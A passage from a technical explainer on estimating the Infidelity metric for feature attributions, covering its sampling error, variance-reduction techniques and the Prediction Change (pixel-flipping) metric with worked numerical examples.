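3. Compute the predicted drop $I_k^\top a$ for each perturbation and the squared gap $r_k = (I_k^\top a - \Delta_k)^2$.
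4. Average the squared gaps:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{INFD}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k .$$

Each $r_k$ has the true Infidelity as its expected value, so the average does too, whatever the value of $K$. The estimator is therefore unbiased. Because the draws are independent, its variance is $\mathrm{Var}(r)/K$, and its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is

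$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{K}} .$$

Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula, so sampling remains possible for images, where a grid is not. The spread of the squared gaps also gives an estimate of the standard error from the same samples. Captum returns only the average, so users have to compute the squared gaps themselves or repeat the call to see how uncertain a score is.

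Optimal scaling biases the estimate slightly downward. The constant $\beta$ contains two expected values, which both Captum and InterpretDL estimate from the same perturbations they use to compute Infidelity. The resulting $\beta$ is the best fit to that sample, so it gives an Infidelity no higher than the true $\beta$ would, and the estimate is too low on average. When the score is linear and the noise Gaussian, the expected value of the estimate is $(1 - 1/K)$ times the true value, which is 10% too low with 10 samples and 0.1% too low with 1,000. With a single sample, scaled Infidelity is zero for any attribution that predicts a nonzero change, because $\beta$ can always scale the predicted change to match the actual one.

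### How large the error is for a linear score

With a linear score and Gaussian noise, the gap $I^\top(a - g)$ is itself a Gaussian variable with mean zero. If its variance is $v$, the squared gap has mean $v$ and variance $2v^2$, so the standard error relative to the true Infidelity is

$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}}{\mathrm{INFD}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{K}} .$$

The noise level, the number of features and the quality of the attribution all cancel out of the formula. The table applies it to gradient times input in the three-feature example, where the true Infidelity at $\sigma = 0.2$ is 1.48.

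| Samples $K$ | Relative standard error | Range of 95% of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 0.48 to 3.03 |
| 20 | 32% | 0.71 to 2.53 |
| 50 | 20% | 0.96 to 2.11 |
| 640 | 5.6% | 1.32 to 1.65 |
| 1,000 | 4.5% | 1.35 to 1.61 |
| 20,000 | 1.0% | 1.45 to 1.51 |

Errors of this size can reverse a comparison. Suppose one attribution has twice the Infidelity of another and the tester draws 10 separate perturbations for each. The worse attribution then gets the better score in about 14% of tests. With 1,000 perturbations each, this almost never happens, but an attribution with only 10% higher Infidelity than another still gets the better score in about 7% of tests.

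The error can be much larger than in the table when a few perturbations produce most of the Infidelity. In general, the relative standard error is $\sqrt{(\kappa - 1)/K}$, where $\kappa = \mathrm{E}[\text{gap}^4]/\mathrm{E}[\text{gap}^2]^2$ measures how unevenly the squared gaps are distributed. A Gaussian gap has $\kappa = 3$, which gives a relative error of 45% with 10 samples. If the tester adds noise to one randomly chosen feature at a time, $\kappa$ for gradient times input rises to 8.5 and the relative error to 87%, because feature 1 has a far larger error than the other two.

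Networks with ReLU units can produce a more extreme version. Suppose the gradient predicts the score change perfectly unless the perturbation crosses a kink, which happens once in 100 draws, and the gap is then always the same size. Here $\kappa$ is 100, and even 1,000 samples leave an error of 31%. With 10 samples, nine out of ten tests would miss the kink and give an Infidelity of zero. The standard error computed from those samples would also be zero, so the tester would have no warning.

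### Noise from the floor

The part of Infidelity that all attributions share, the floor, makes differences between them harder to detect. For the curved version of the three-feature score, the gradient has an Infidelity of 0.15 at $\sigma = 0.2$, all of it from the floor. An attribution that is 0.5 too high for every feature has an Infidelity of 0.18. On the linear score, the two values would be 0 and 0.03, and a single perturbation would almost always be enough to tell which attribution was better, because the gradient's gap is always zero.

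With curvature, the true difference is still 0.03, but the squared gaps now have standard deviations of 0.27 and 0.36. If the tester draws separate perturbations for the two attributions, the estimated difference has a standard error of $0.45/\sqrt{K}$. The tester then needs about 890 samples per attribution for the true difference to be twice this standard error.

A rough rule follows for cases where the floor $F$ is much larger than the difference $D$ and the gaps are roughly Gaussian. Each estimate then has a standard error of about $F\sqrt{2/K}$, the difference between two separate estimates has one of $2F/\sqrt{K}$, and $D$ is twice that when

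$$K \approx 16\left(\frac{F}{D}\right)^2 .$$

A difference of 1% of the floor would take 160,000 samples. Using the same perturbations for both attributions cancels much of this noise.

The floor is less noisy when the curvature changes the score by almost the same amount for every perturbation. The floor is then nearly constant and adds little to the variance, as happens in the uniform-curvature example as the number of features grows. Measuring the spread of the squared gaps would show which case applies to a real network.

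### Grading one explanation or comparing methods

The errors so far concern a single explanation. Someone who wants to know whether the explanation of one loan denial is accurate has only that input to work with, and a large $K$ is the only way to reduce the error of the plain estimator. Most published comparisons ask which of several methods has the lowest Infidelity on average over many inputs. If a tester draws $N$ inputs at random and $K$ independent perturbations for each, the variance of the overall average is

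$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\right),$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the true Infidelity from one input to another, and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the squared gap at a single input, averaged over inputs. Increasing $K$ reduces only the second term. Increasing $N$ reduces both.

The next table applies the formula to the numbers of inputs and samples used in published studies, assuming that the gaps are Gaussian and that the standard deviation of the true Infidelity across inputs equals its mean. These assumptions make $V_{\text{within}}$ four times $V_{\text{between}}$. The percentages show the effect of each design and are not measurements of the studies' errors.

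| Design | $N$ | $K$ | Error for one explanation | Error of the average, from perturbations only | Error of the average, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 50 | 1,000 | 4.5% | 0.9% | 14% |
| Gevaert and colleagues | 256 | 1,000 | 4.5% | 0.4% | 6.3% |
| *FRInGe* | 1,001 | 50 | 20% | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| Iselborn and colleagues, images | 3,072 | 640 | 5.6% | 0.14% | 1.8% |
| The same images with fewer samples | 3,072 | 20 | 32% | 0.8% | 2.0% |

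The first and third designs use almost the same number of perturbed inputs, about 50,000, but the one with more images has less than a quarter of the other's total error. In the last two rows, reducing $K$ from 640 to 20 cuts the number of model runs by 97% and raises the total error only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

Taken alone, the formula suggests using one perturbation per input and as many inputs as possible. But each new input also needs an attribution, which may be expensive. If computing the attribution and the unperturbed score costs $c_0$ per input and each perturbed run costs $c_1$, the smallest variance for a given budget comes from

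$$K = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{V_{\text{between}}}\cdot\frac{c_0}{c_1}} .$$

Under the table's assumptions, this gives 3 or 4 samples for the gradient, which takes about as much compute as three model runs, and 64 samples for a LIME explanation that takes 1,024 runs.

Optimal scaling is another reason not to make $K$ too small. Estimating $\beta$ biases Infidelity in the same direction for every input, so averaging over more inputs doesn't remove the bias. In the linear Gaussian case, a scaled Infidelity with 10 samples per input is about 10% too low whether the tester uses 50 inputs or 50,000. The bias is the same proportion for every attribution in that case, so it doesn't change their order unless one of them is all zeros. An all-zero attribution has nothing to scale, so its estimate doesn't have this bias. An attribution unrelated to the score changes would on average get an Infidelity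 10% lower, although the true values are equal.

The formula also holds for the difference between two methods tested on the same inputs, with the variances of the difference replacing those of a single score. An input with high curvature raises the Infidelity of both methods, and much of that effect cancels in the difference. Gevaert and colleagues use this cancellation when they compare methods with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is based on the difference on each image and doesn't assume that these differences are Gaussian.

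They also measured the two kinds of variance for a related metric, Sensitivity-n. They repeated the whole estimate 100 times on each of 256 images and divided the variance within images by the total variance. On large images, noise made up a much bigger share of the variance for the standard version than for one that removes whole segments of the image. The same experiment on Infidelity would show directly how many samples are needed to compare methods.

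Results for other metrics also suggest that averages over a dataset need few samples per input. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) estimates how explanations respond to input transformations that leave the prediction unchanged. The estimates, averaged over a test set, had settled by 50 random transformations per input. That study didn't test Infidelity, whose squared gaps may vary more.

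### The resampling experiment

Iselborn and colleagues measured the sampling error of Infidelity on ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion images. They generated 640 perturbations and computed the model's score for each. For each sample size of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640, they drew that many perturbations from the 640 and computed Infidelity, repeating this 64 times. They estimated the error as the standard deviation of the 64 results. They averaged the means and standard deviations over all the settings of each attribution method.

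The resulting intervals, one standard deviation either side of the mean, overlapped strongly between methods. Iselborn and colleagues concluded that methods, or settings of the same method, are difficult to distinguish without many model evaluations. They described 640 perturbations as necessary for a reliable evaluation and used that number when comparing run times.

They point out that the procedure understates the error, since large draws from the same pool consist mostly of the same perturbations. If no perturbation can occur twice in a draw, the standard deviation for a draw of size $n$ is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{1 - n/640}$. The understatement is under 2% at 20 perturbations, 13% at 160 and 29% at 320. Dividing by the factor would correct it for any draw smaller than 640. At 640 every draw is the whole pool, so the standard deviation is zero whatever the true error.

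It matters more whether the intervals describe single images or the average over the dataset. The paper doesn't specify this, but the size of the intervals is a clue. The plot covers Infidelity values from 0.0004 to 0.0008, and LIME's scores on Inception, the deep network used for these images, are close to 0.00064. For a single image and 20 perturbations, the linear Gaussian formula gives an error of 32%, or about 0.0002, so one interval would fill most of the plot. For an average over 3,072 images with independent perturbations, the table's 0.8% error is 0.000005, which would be barely visible.

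The wide overlap therefore suggests that the intervals measure the error for single images. Alternatively, the experiment may have used the same noise for every image, in which case the errors would not average out in the usual way. If the intervals are for single images, the experiment shows that 20 or 40 perturbations are too few to grade one explanation, but it doesn't show that a comparison over thousands of images needs 640 for each.

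Two methods can differ clearly even when their intervals overlap. Both methods' errors come from the same perturbations and partly from the same floor, so they tend to rise and fall together. In the curved example with 320 perturbations, the interval for the gradient runs from 0.135 to 0.165, and the interval for the attribution with the 0.5 errors runs from 0.160 to 0.200. These overlap, but the difference on shared perturbations is 0.030 with a standard error of 0.012. The appendix of *FRInGe*, which reports intervals for its own comparisons, warns that overlap is descriptive and not a paired significance test. Iselborn and colleagues could have run a paired test on their data by computing the difference between two methods in each of the 64 draws.

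Their LIME results suggest that paired differences may be much more precise. Across the 1,536 LIME configurations on the Inception network, each configuration's average Infidelity falls between about 0.000639 and 0.0006405, a spread of only 0.23%. If each configuration had separate perturbations and the gaps were Gaussian, each average would have an error of at least 0.10%. Noise alone would then spread 1,536 equally good configurations over about 0.7%, three times the observed range. So either the configurations shared their perturbations or the squared gaps vary much less than in the Gaussian case. Either way, the separate intervals are a poor guide to whether the small differences between configurations are real.

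### Sample counts in practice

The number of samples varies by a factor of 100 or more. Captum's default is 10 perturbations per input, which gives a 45% error for a single explanation in the linear Gaussian case. Quantus also defaults to 10, but uses square patches instead of Gaussian noise. Attribench has no default, so the user must choose a number. For long texts, InterpretDL hides randomly chosen words from the model. It draws 200 of these perturbations, 40 for each of five shares of the text from 1% to 5%.

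Researchers usually use more perturbations. Yeh and colleagues evaluated each Infidelity score with 1,000, and Gevaert and colleagues adopted that number to match the original code. Iselborn and colleagues used 1,280 on HELOC. To reduce computation on ISIC, they used 640 and evaluated Infidelity on only 3,072 of the 11,487 validation images. *FRInGe* (2026) uses 50 for each of its 1,001 ImageNet images. An Infidelity value for one of those images would be a rough estimate, but the paper reports averages. Its 95% intervals come from the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the images at random. If each image has its own perturbations, these intervals include both the variation between images and the sampling noise.

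Finding the attribution with the lowest Infidelity takes more samples than scoring a given one, because the tester must estimate one coefficient per feature instead of a single average. Yeh and colleagues used 20,000 perturbations for this. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with fewer than 784 perturbations the estimated matrix $M$ has no inverse, and with only slightly more the coefficients would be very noisy.

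## Ways to make Infidelity cheaper or steadier

Two of the remedies below, reusing the model's outputs and sharing perturbations between attributions, already exist in software for fidelity metrics. Experiments with a related metric provide evidence for a third, perturbing segments of an image. Mirrored pairs, control variates and evenly spread directions are standard Monte Carlo techniques. The savings given for them come from applying the formulas to Infidelity, not from experiments.

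### Reusing the model's outputs

The perturbed inputs $x - I_k$ don't depend on the attribution, so a tester can run the model on them once, record the score changes $\Delta_k$, and reuse these to evaluate any number of attributions of the same input. Each further attribution requires only computing the dot products $I_k^\top a$.

Reusing model runs saves a lot of computation when comparing many settings of one method. Scoring 1,536 LIME configurations on 3,072 images would take about 3 billion model runs with 640 separate perturbations for each explanation, but about 2 million with reuse. Prediction Change can't share runs as widely because each explanation removes features in its own order. The difference in computation between the two metrics therefore depends on the number of explanations.

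The library attribench runs the model once per perturbation and multiplies the perturbation by every method's attribution before drawing the next one. It can also compute Infidelity for both the logit and the probability from the same run. Captum takes one attribution per call, and each call draws new perturbations and runs the model again. Iselborn and colleagues, who used Captum, stored the attributions on disk. This avoids recomputing the attributions, but not the model's scores on perturbed inputs.

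Storing 640 perturbations of a 224 × 224 color image for later use takes about 385 megabytes, but saving the random seed and regenerating them avoids this. For small inputs, it is more compact to store the sample averages of $I I^\top$, $I\Delta$ and $\Delta^2$, which are enough to reproduce the estimate for any attribution, with or without optimal scaling. For the 20 features of HELOC, that is 231 numbers per input.

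Replacing the sample average of $I I^\top$ with its exact value $M$ can add noise. For the gradient of a linear score, every squared gap is zero, so the ordinary estimate is exactly right. In the three-feature example with $\sigma = 0.2$, using the exact $M$ gives 0.56 minus the sample average of $\Delta^2$. With 640 samples, this estimate has a standard error of 0.03 and is negative about half the time.

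Reusing perturbations can also bias the scores. If a tester picks the best of 1,536 configurations on one set of perturbations, the winner's score is too good on average, because the choice favors configurations that happen to fit those samples. The bias is larger if LIME fitted its linear model to the same perturbations. With 20 features, 100 Gaussian perturbations and errors that behave like independent noise, an unpenalized fit would have an Infidelity about 36% lower on the perturbations it was fitted to than on new ones. Scoring the chosen explanation again on new perturbations removes both biases.

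### Comparing attributions on the same perturbations

Reuse has a second benefit, because attributions scored on the same perturbations share much of their sampling noise. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the squared gaps of two attributions for the same perturbation. The estimated difference in Infidelity is the average of $r_1 - r_2$, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat D) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r_1) + \mathrm{Var}(r_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_1, r_2)}{K}.$$

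With separate perturbations the covariance is zero. With shared ones it is usually positive, because a perturbation that changes the score in an unexpected way produces a large gap for both attributions. Writing $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two predicted changes makes the cancellation visible:

$$r_1 - r_2 = (p_1 - \Delta)^2 - (p_2 - \Delta)^2 = (p_1 - p_2)(p_1 + p_2 - 2\Delta).$$

The $\Delta^2$ term has disappeared. If the two attributions are similar, $p_1 - p_2$ is small for every perturbation, so the noise in the difference is small too.

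In the curved version of the three-feature score, the gradient and an attribution that is 0.5 too high for every feature differ by 0.03 in Infidelity. Detecting this difference takes about 890 perturbations per attribution if each attribution is tested on a separate set. If both are tested on the same set, about 195 perturbations are enough, because the two squared gaps have a correlation of 0.81. Sharing perturbations therefore reduces the total number of runs to about a ninth.

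The advantage of sharing perturbations grows as the attributions become more alike. If the error per feature is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the true difference is only 0.0003. Separate perturbations then require about 6.4 million runs per attribution, while shared ones require about 19,000 in total.

Sharing perturbations can increase the variance of the estimated difference in Infidelity when the two attributions fail on different perturbations. Suppose the tester changes one of three features at a time, and each attribution is wrong about a different feature by the same amount. The covariance is then negative, and the variance of the difference is 50% higher than with separate samples of the same size. But sharing halves the number of model runs, and a negative covariance can at most double the variance. So for a fixed number of runs, sharing is never worse when comparing two attributions by plain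 Infidelity.

Sharing perturbations between explanations makes only their comparison steadier, and the score of a single explanation remains as uncertain as before. Captum users can share perturbations by resetting the random seed before each call, although the model still runs each time. Keeping the perturbations for different inputs independent lets the noise average out over the dataset.

### Mirrored pairs

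Antithetic sampling draws half of the perturbations $I$ at random and adds the mirror image $-I$ of each. The textbook *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) explains when this helps. Any function splits into an odd part, which changes sign at the mirrored point, and an even part, which doesn't. In a mirrored pair the odd parts cancel, but the even parts are identical, so the second run adds no information about them. For a fixed number of runs, the method removes the variance of the odd part and doubles that of the even part.

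For a quadratic score, the gap is $L + Q$, where $L = I^\top(a - g)$ is the linear error and $Q = \tfrac12 I^\top H I$ comes from curvature. Replacing $I$ with $-I$ reverses the sign of $L$ but not of $Q$, so the two squared gaps are

$$(L + Q)^2 = L^2 + 2LQ + Q^2, \qquad (-L + Q)^2 = L^2 - 2LQ + Q^2 .$$

The squared gaps of a mirrored pair average to $L^2 + Q^2$, so mirroring removes only the cross term, whose expected value was already zero. If the score is linear, $Q$ is zero and both runs give the same squared gap, so 640 mirrored perturbations give an estimate only as precise as 320 independent ones. The same happens when the attribution is the gradient of a quadratic score, because $L$ is then zero.

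Mirrored pairs are much more useful for comparing attributions on shared perturbations. For any score, the average squared gap of a pair is

$$\left(p - \frac{s(x + I) - s(x - I)}{2}\right)^2 + \left(s(x) - \frac{s(x + I) + s(x - I)}{2}\right)^2 .$$

The second square doesn't contain the attribution, so it cancels in the difference between two attributions' Infidelity scores. In the curved example this removes all the noise from curvature. The difference of 0.03 is twice its standard error after about 16 runs, compared with 195 without mirroring.

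Real networks won't match this, because their scores are not exactly quadratic. If a perturbation crosses a kink in a ReLU network and its mirror image doesn't, half of the resulting gap is odd and remains in the first square.

The method also needs a symmetric distribution. It works for Gaussian noise around the input but not for removing features, because the mirror image of setting a pixel to zero is doubling its value. With a noisy baseline, the tester can mirror the noise around the baseline. In the linear example, gradient times input scores 65.48 on that test, and most of the variance comes from the noise multiplied by the long step to the baseline. This term is odd in the noise, so mirroring cancels it and lowers the variance by a factor of about 44.

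### Subtracting a part with a known average

A control variate approximates the sampled quantity and has an exact average that the tester already knows. The tester samples only the difference between the quantity and its approximation, then adds the known average. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* shows that the estimate stays unbiased and that its variance depends only on how much the difference varies.

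For a differentiable model, the squared linear error is a natural choice. Its average under Gaussian noise on all features is $\sigma^2\lVert a - g\rVert^2$, so the estimator is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{INFD}}_{\text{cv}} = \sigma^2\lVert a - g\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[(I_k^\top a - \Delta_k)^2 - \big(I_k^\top (a - g)\big)^2\Big].$$

Computing $g$ takes one extra backward pass, and the same gradient can be reused for every attribution of that input. For other perturbations, the known average is $(a - g)^\top M (a - g)$. If the noise affects a random $k$ of the $d$ features, this average is $\frac{k}{d}\sigma^2\lVert a - g\rVert^2$.

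On a linear score, the bracket is zero for every perturbation, so the estimate is exact. With curvature, the bracket equals $2LQ + Q^2$. This method therefore removes the $L^2$ term, while mirrored pairs remove $2LQ$ and leave $L^2$. The table shows how many perturbed model runs each method needs in the curved example, with $\sigma = 0.2$, to reach a standard error of 10% of the true value.

| Method | Gradient (0.15) | Gradient times input (1.63) | Difference of 0.03, shared perturbations |
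|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 320 | 268 | 4,867 |
| Mirrored pairs | 640 | 380 | 400 |
| Control variate | 320 | 81 | 4,667 |
| Both | 640 | 6 | 2 (exact) |

Neither method reduces the noise in the gradient's own score, because all of that noise comes from the floor. The methods therefore help little with grading a single good explanation, but they let a tester grade poor ones with little computation.

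The control variate can fail to reduce the variance, and can even increase it, when the gradient at $x$ predicts the score changes poorly, as can happen in a network with many kinks. Multiplying the control term by a coefficient fitted to the samples prevents the increase, apart from a small error from estimating the coefficient.

*Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2023) reports that control variates greatly reduced the sampling noise of Shapley values on several high-dimensional datasets, with almost no extra computation. The experiments covered the attributions, not the metrics that score them.

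Gradients can also replace the score changes in a comparison. Under Gaussian noise on all features, the decomposition of Infidelity around the best attribution $a^*$ gives

$$\mathrm{INFD}(a_1) - \mathrm{INFD}(a_2) = \sigma^2 (a_1 - a_2)^\top (a_1 + a_2 - 2a^*),$$

where $a^*$ is the average gradient over noisy copies of the input. This expression is linear in $a^*$, so putting in an average over a finite sample of gradients gives an unbiased estimate. In the curved example, its variance per sample is about a ninth of that of the ordinary paired difference. A gradient takes about three times as much compute as a model run, so the net saving is about threefold.

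### Spreading the perturbations more evenly

Perturbations drawn independently cluster in some directions and leave gaps in others. Drawing them in blocks of $d$ random orthogonal directions spreads them more evenly. If each length is drawn from the same distribution as the length of a Gaussian noise vector, every perturbation is still Gaussian on its own, so the estimate remains unbiased.

For a linear score, the squared components of the error $a - g$ along $d$ perpendicular directions always add up to $\lVert a - g\rVert^2$, so only the random lengths contribute noise. The variance falls to $3/(d + 2)$ of its value under independent sampling. With the 20 features of HELOC, it falls by a factor of about 7.

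Making the directions exactly perpendicular brings almost no gain with images, because random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions are already nearly perpendicular. Using 640 exactly perpendicular directions would lower the variance by less than half a percent. The formula also covers only the linear part of the gap, so it doesn't show how much noise from the floor would remain.

Quasi-Monte Carlo methods use sequences of points that fill the space more evenly than random draws. They work best for smooth functions of few variables. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* notes that deterministic integration rules often require a differentiable function, while ordinary Monte Carlo does not. Networks with kinks do not meet that requirement.

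*Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) pairs each random ordering of the features with its reverse, under both ordinary and quasi-Monte Carlo sampling. This often made the estimates converge more than twice as fast on well-conditioned data, but helped little on poorly conditioned data, such as data with strongly correlated features. These results are again for Shapley values, and reversing a feature ordering is different from mirroring noise.

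Importance sampling is a poor way to handle rare kinks when there are many features. The tester draws wider noise, which crosses kinks more often, and weights each sample to correct for the change. The weights become more uneven with every added feature. If the noise is 10% wider than the original noise, the effective number of samples falls by about a quarter with 20 features and by a factor of about 160,000 with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

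### Perturbing segments instead of pixels

Gevaert and colleagues proposed a version of Sensitivity-n that divides an image into segments and removes random subsets of segments instead of pixels. A segment's attribution is the average of its pixels' attributions. Both the standard and segmented metrics use 100 random subsets.

They also computed a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared mean divided by the variance, from their repeated estimates on each image. The segmented version had a clearly higher ratio on the three datasets of large images (ImageNet, Caltech-256 and Places-365). The improvement was smaller on the five datasets of small images. The segmented version also ranked attribution methods more consistently across large images.

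Gevaert and colleagues say the standard version has this problem because the number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the number of pixels. This can't be the whole explanation, because the error of a random sample depends on how much the sampled values vary, not on how many subsets are possible. The strength of the signal may explain more. Removing scattered pixels from a large image may change the score in ways that no attribution predicts well, while attributions may better predict the effect of removing whole regions. A stronger correlation is easier to detect. For roughly Gaussian data and 100 subsets, a true correlation of 0.1 has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1, while a correlation of 0.5 has a ratio of about 44.

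The result doesn't show that segments would reduce the noise of Infidelity, which uses squared differences instead of a correlation. Yeh and colleagues grouped ImageNet pixels into 2-by-2 blocks to save memory when inverting the matrix $M$ for the optimal attribution, not to reduce noise. For a 224-by-224 image with one attribution value per pixel, the grouping cuts that matrix from about 2.5 billion entries to 157 million.

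Using segments also means that two attributions with the same average in every segment get the same score, even if one concentrates its values on the decisive pixels and the other spreads them evenly across the segment. This is acceptable for LIME on images, which assigns one value to each segment anyway, but it ignores the pixel-level detail in a gradient.

### Exact Infidelity for a small set of perturbations

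If the perturbation distribution allows only a few changes, the tester can run the model on all of them. The expected value is then a finite sum, with each squared gap weighted by its probability. For changes to one feature at a time, all equally likely,

$$\mathrm{INFD}(a) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(\delta_i a_i - [\,s(x) - s(x - \delta_i e_i)\,]\big)^2,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the size of the change to feature $i$ and $e_i$ is the vector with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. This takes $d + 1$ model runs, one for the original input and one for each feature, and the result has no sampling error.

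For baseline-oriented attributions, the prediction is $a_i$ instead of $\delta_i a_i$. The earlier results for setting one feature of the linear example to zero use this form. They are 0 for gradient times input and 37/3 for the gradient. These values are exact, and computing them takes only four model runs.

| Perturbations | Model runs for the exact value |
|---|---|
| One feature at a time, HELOC | 21 |
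| One of 100 segments at a time | 101 |
| All squares 1 to 10 pixels wide, MNIST | 5,606 |
| One input value at a time, 224-pixel color image | 150,529 |
| All squares 10 to 30 pixels wide, 224-pixel image | 883,296 |
| All subsets of 20 features | 1,048,576 |

Yeh and colleagues sampled 1,000 squares for each MNIST score. If each square lies fully inside the image, evaluating every possible square would take between five and six times as many runs. If all squares are also equally likely, drawing 1,000 of them without repetition lowers the standard error by about 9%.

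Gaussian noise on one random feature at a time allows infinitely many changes, but it needs only $d$ one-dimensional integrals. A standard integration rule, three-point Gauss–Hermite quadrature, evaluates each one at 0 and at $\pm\sqrt{3}\,\sigma$. Since no change means no gap, the tester needs two perturbed runs per feature, and the weighted result is

$$\mathrm{INFD}(a) \approx \frac{1}{6d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big[r\big(\sqrt3\,\sigma e_i\big) + r\big(-\sqrt3\,\sigma e_i\big)\Big],$$

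where $r(I)$ is the squared gap for perturbation $I$. This is exact for a quadratic score and takes 41 runs on HELOC. For other scores it is an approximation, and a kink between the chosen points can make it inaccurate.

Changing one feature at a time can't detect interactions. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), the attribution (1, 1) gets a perfect score, although removing both features lowers the output by only 1. If the changes are extremely small, Infidelity becomes proportional to $\lVert a - g\rVert^2$, so it measures only the distance between the attribution $a$ and the gradient $g$.

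Simple models can avoid sampling even when the noise affects all features at once. In a logistic regression, the score change depends on the perturbation only through the single number $w^\top I$, where $w$ are the weights. If $q$ is the logistic function, $\ell$ the logit at $x$, and $t$ a Gaussian variable with variance $\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$, then

$$\mathrm{INFD}(a) = \sigma^2\lVert a\rVert^2 - 2\sigma^2 (a^\top w)\,\mathrm{E}[q'(\ell - t)] + \mathrm{E}\big[(q(\ell) - q(\ell - t))^2\big].$$

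Both expected values are one-dimensional integrals that a computer can evaluate almost instantly, however many features the model has.

For deeper networks, Yeh and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gradient's Infidelity, $\tfrac12 C^2\,\mathrm{E}\lVert I\rVert^4$, where $C$ is the largest curvature in the region that the perturbations reach. In the curved example the bound is 0.30, twice the true value of 0.15. Computing it doesn't require running the model on random perturbations, but $C$ is hard to compute for a large network, and with ReLU units no finite $C$ exists if the region contains a kink.

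## Prediction Change: removing features in order of importance

Prediction Change needs no random perturbations, because the attribution itself determines which altered inputs the tester evaluates. If the ranking is right, removing the top features first should lower the score quickly, and removing the bottom features first should keep it high for as long as possible. The tester measures both:

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
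2. Replace the top feature with its baseline value, run the model and record the score. Do the same with the next feature, leaving the earlier ones at the baseline, until no original values remain. Researchers call this order "most relevant first", or MoRF.
3. Return to the original input and repeat in the reverse order, "least relevant first", or LeRF.
4. At each step, subtract the MoRF score from the LeRF score, and add up the differences.

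If there are many features, the tester replaces a block of them at each step.

Iselborn and colleagues define the Prediction Change at step $t$ as

$$\mathrm{PC}_t = s\big(x^{(t)}\big) - s\big(x^{(t-1)}\big),$$

where $x^{(t)}$ is the input after $t$ steps. A negative value means that the score fell. The changes always add up to $s(x') - s(x)$, whatever the order, so their plain sum contains no information about the ranking. What matters is how early the falls and rises occur. The area between the perturbation curves (ABPC) measures this over $T$ steps:

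$$\mathrm{ABPC} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\Big[s\big(x^{(t)}_{\mathrm{LeRF}}\big) - s\big(x^{(t)}_{\mathrm{MoRF}}\big)\Big].$$

Higher values are better. In the unweighted version every $w_t$ is 1. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, use cubic weights, which up to a constant factor are $w_t = ((T - t + 1)/T)^3$. With 20 steps, the first five carry 67% of the total weight and the last ten carry 7%. Iselborn and colleagues adopted the weighted area from an earlier paper by Šimić's group.

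### The calculation for three features

In the running example, $s(z) = 3z_1 + z_2 - 2z_3$, the input is (−1, 2, 1) and the baseline is zero. Gradient times input gives the attribution (−3, 2, −2), so MoRF removes feature 2 first, then feature 3, then feature 1.

| Step | MoRF removes | Change | Score | LeRF removes | Change | Score | LeRF minus MoRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | −3 | – | – | −3 | 0 |
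| 1 | Feature 2 | −2 | −5 | Feature 1 | +3 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | Feature 3 | +2 | −3 | Feature 3 | +2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | Feature 1 | +3 | 0 | Feature 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The unweighted area is 10, the highest of the six possible orders. The reverse order gives −10. With cubic weights, the area is about 6.5 instead of 10. Other papers divide the unweighted area by the number of steps, which gives 3.3, or by the number of points on the curve including the original input, which gives 2.5. Values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

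For a linear score, a short formula shows how each feature affects the unweighted area. If $\varphi_i$ is the drop in score from removing feature $i$, and $r_i$ is the feature's position in the MoRF order, then

$$\mathrm{ABPC} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \varphi_i\,(d + 1 - 2r_i).$$

Features at the two ends of the ranking affect the score most. Feature 3 is in the middle, so MoRF and LeRF both remove it second, and its effect cancels completely.

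### From pixel flipping to deletion and insertion curves

The method began with images of handwritten digits. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced a way to distribute a network's score among the pixels and tested it by flipping pixels between black and white. In one test, they explained why a 3 might be an 8, then flipped the pixels that the explanation marked as evidence against an 8. Partway through, the classifier classified the 3 as an 8. When they used the same procedure to turn a 4 into a 9, the prediction for 9 rose only moderately.

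Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the idea to color photographs. They used each heatmap only to rank locations, then replaced 9-by-9-pixel regions with random colors in that order. They stopped after 100 regions, about 16% of the image, and measured the average fall in score along the MoRF curve. Their own method, layer-wise relevance propagation, did best. Heatmaps of gradient size did worst, and on one of the three photo collections did worse than a random order.

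Samek and colleagues introduced the LeRF order and the area between the curves in an appendix, to compare ways of removing information. They noted that a large area depends on the heatmap, the model's score and the replacement method together. A poor replacement method can therefore produce a small area even if the attribution is good.

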